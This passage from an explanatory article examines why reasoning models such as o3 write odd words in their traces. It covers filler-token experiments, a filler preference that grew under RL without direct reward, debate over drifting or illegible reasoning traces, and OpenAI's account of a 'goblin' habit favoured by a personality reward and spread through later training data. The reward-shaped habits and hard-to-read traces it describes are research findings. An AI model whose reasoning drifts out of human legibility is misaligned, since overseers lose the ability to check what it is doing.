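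Filler doesn't help every model, and the choice of filler can matter a lot. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, but GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that helped most when the prompt contained ten examples did the most harm when it contained none. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, mainly in smaller models, but more than 64 copies of a padding token severely reduced accuracy in all but one of the models tested.

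Filler can help a model without adding computation about the question. In one of their multiplication tests, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, and the benefit remained. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

### A filler habit that grew during RL

Baherwani and colleagues also came close to producing a superstition in an experiment. They gave Qwen3-235B ten examples, each with a randomly chosen type of filler before the answer, and let it write its own filler for new problems. They then trained it with RL, giving credit only to the answer tokens. The reward did not depend on the filler.

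The model nevertheless developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On longer arithmetic problems, its preferences kept changing until late in training. It also began writing new kinds of filler, such as lists of cities. On multiplication, writing its preferred filler increased the share of problems that it solved at least once in eight attempts by only 1.07%, and no advantage from filler lasted after training.

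The filler tokens received no direct credit, so the preferences must have changed through weights that the filler and the answers share. Rewarding good answers also strengthened habits that seem to have contributed little to those answers. However, some kinds of filler worked better than others before training, so part of the preference might be vestigial rather than superstitious. A habit with almost no benefit still became dominant within a few dozen steps, which makes a similar origin for "marinade" more plausible.

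### Could "marinade" be a placeholder?

The filler experiments suggest that repeated words may give o3 extra computation, but the experimental conditions differed from o3's normal reasoning. The models in those experiments could not reason in words, so filler dots were their only source of extra computation. o3 writes thousands of ordinary tokens, which provide computation and also carry results from one step to the next. Brauer and colleagues found that the gains from filler levelled off and then declined when it became very long. A model that already has a long trace should therefore gain little from another fifty copies of "illusions".

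The placeholder idea may be a better explanation of why odd words do so little harm than of why they appear. If a model can keep calculating while it writes a meaningless word, the word hardly hurts its performance, so training does little to remove it.

### Drift, shorthand or later fine-tuning?

Researchers who read these traces mostly agree that the endless repetitions are useless. They disagree about where the strange language comes from and whether other models should develop it.

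1a3orn examined a milder kind of odd text in a 2026 essay. DeepSeek-V3.2's traces become terse as they go on, with missing verbs, missing spaces and abbreviated names. The abbreviations often save no tokens, so the terse style doesn't seem to be a new code for saving them, even though DeepSeek penalised long responses during training. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn's version with the full words took 89.

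1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating the hurried notes of people solving problems. Some of its errors also look human, such as a Chinese character that is easy to select by mistake on a phonetic keyboard. If 1a3orn is right, the model learned this shorthand from human writing. If it had developed a more efficient language instead, its abbreviations would have used fewer tokens.

That explanation doesn't cover o3, because people don't write "disclaim disclaim" in their notes. Caleb Biddulph replied that o3's language had probably drifted because nothing in its training encouraged it to keep writing like a person. Schoen compared o3's writing before safety training to hasty notes on a phone, in a personal shorthand that nobody else could read. Schoen blames most of the repetitive loops on safety training, during which OpenAI fine-tuned the model directly on reasoning traces. Drift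 may therefore explain the new meanings, and safety training may explain much of the repetition.

Schoen expects any model to drift like this under RL on final answers unless its developer takes steps to keep the traces readable. nostalgebraist doubts this, because models from many other companies, including some more capable than o3, write much more normal English. Schoen replied that those companies may have trained their models' traces to be readable, which outsiders usually can't check. nostalgebraist objected that, by this reasoning, strange traces would support Schoen's view but normal traces would never count against it.

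Meta's technical report on its Code World Model, which commenters on 1a3orn's typology quote, gives Schoen some support. Meta observed that gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in RL, but can increase again later when training reinforces successful attempts that contain it, especially on software engineering tasks. This is how a superstitious habit would begin, and it happened outside OpenAI. But Meta's observation doesn't rule out that the gibberish helped in those attempts.

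Other attempts to find such text in open models have been less successful. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes how hard it is to reproduce and the limitations of using language models as judges. Jose has also heard that the judge in the 14-model study gave high illegibility scores to some text that was merely hard to follow.

GPT-5 shares much of o3's vocabulary, but this may not be independent evidence. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's traces, in which case GPT-5 inherited "marinade" rather than developing it separately. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B doesn't seem to use these words, so outside researchers can't use it to study the habit. A vocabulary found in only some of one company's models looks more like an accident of that company's training than a discovery about how to reason well.

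### OpenAI's goblins

The history of the word "goblin" is much clearer, because OpenAI could examine the rewards. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Both had become more common, but the increase did not seem alarming.

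The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions told the model to use playful language and avoid taking itself too seriously. Responses with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. Differences between tasks can't explain the result, because each comparison used the same task. The higher scores might have come from a playful style that often accompanied the words, rather than from the words themselves.

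The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The special reward applied only to the Nerdy samples, so the habit must have started there. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs, including those that mention goblins, can become fine-tuning data and make later models more likely to write the same words.

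OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal habits, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage these mentions.

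"Goblin" began in the Nerdy personality, where a reward signal favoured it, so its use there was not superstitious. It was also not functional in the sense used here, because mentioning goblins doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct. The word spread outside that personality without the reward, much as a superstition would. GPT-5.5's use of it probably came at least partly from earlier models' outputs.

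Users saw the goblins in ChatGPT's answers and could complain about them, but words in a hidden reasoning trace can spread for longer before anyone notices. OpenAI could apply the same method to o3 by comparing the rewards of attempts at the same problem with and without "marinade". If the attempts with the word did not score higher, a direct reward for the word probably would not explain why o3 uses it. To find out whether the word helps o3 reason, OpenAI would also need to replace it partway through a trace and let the model continue.
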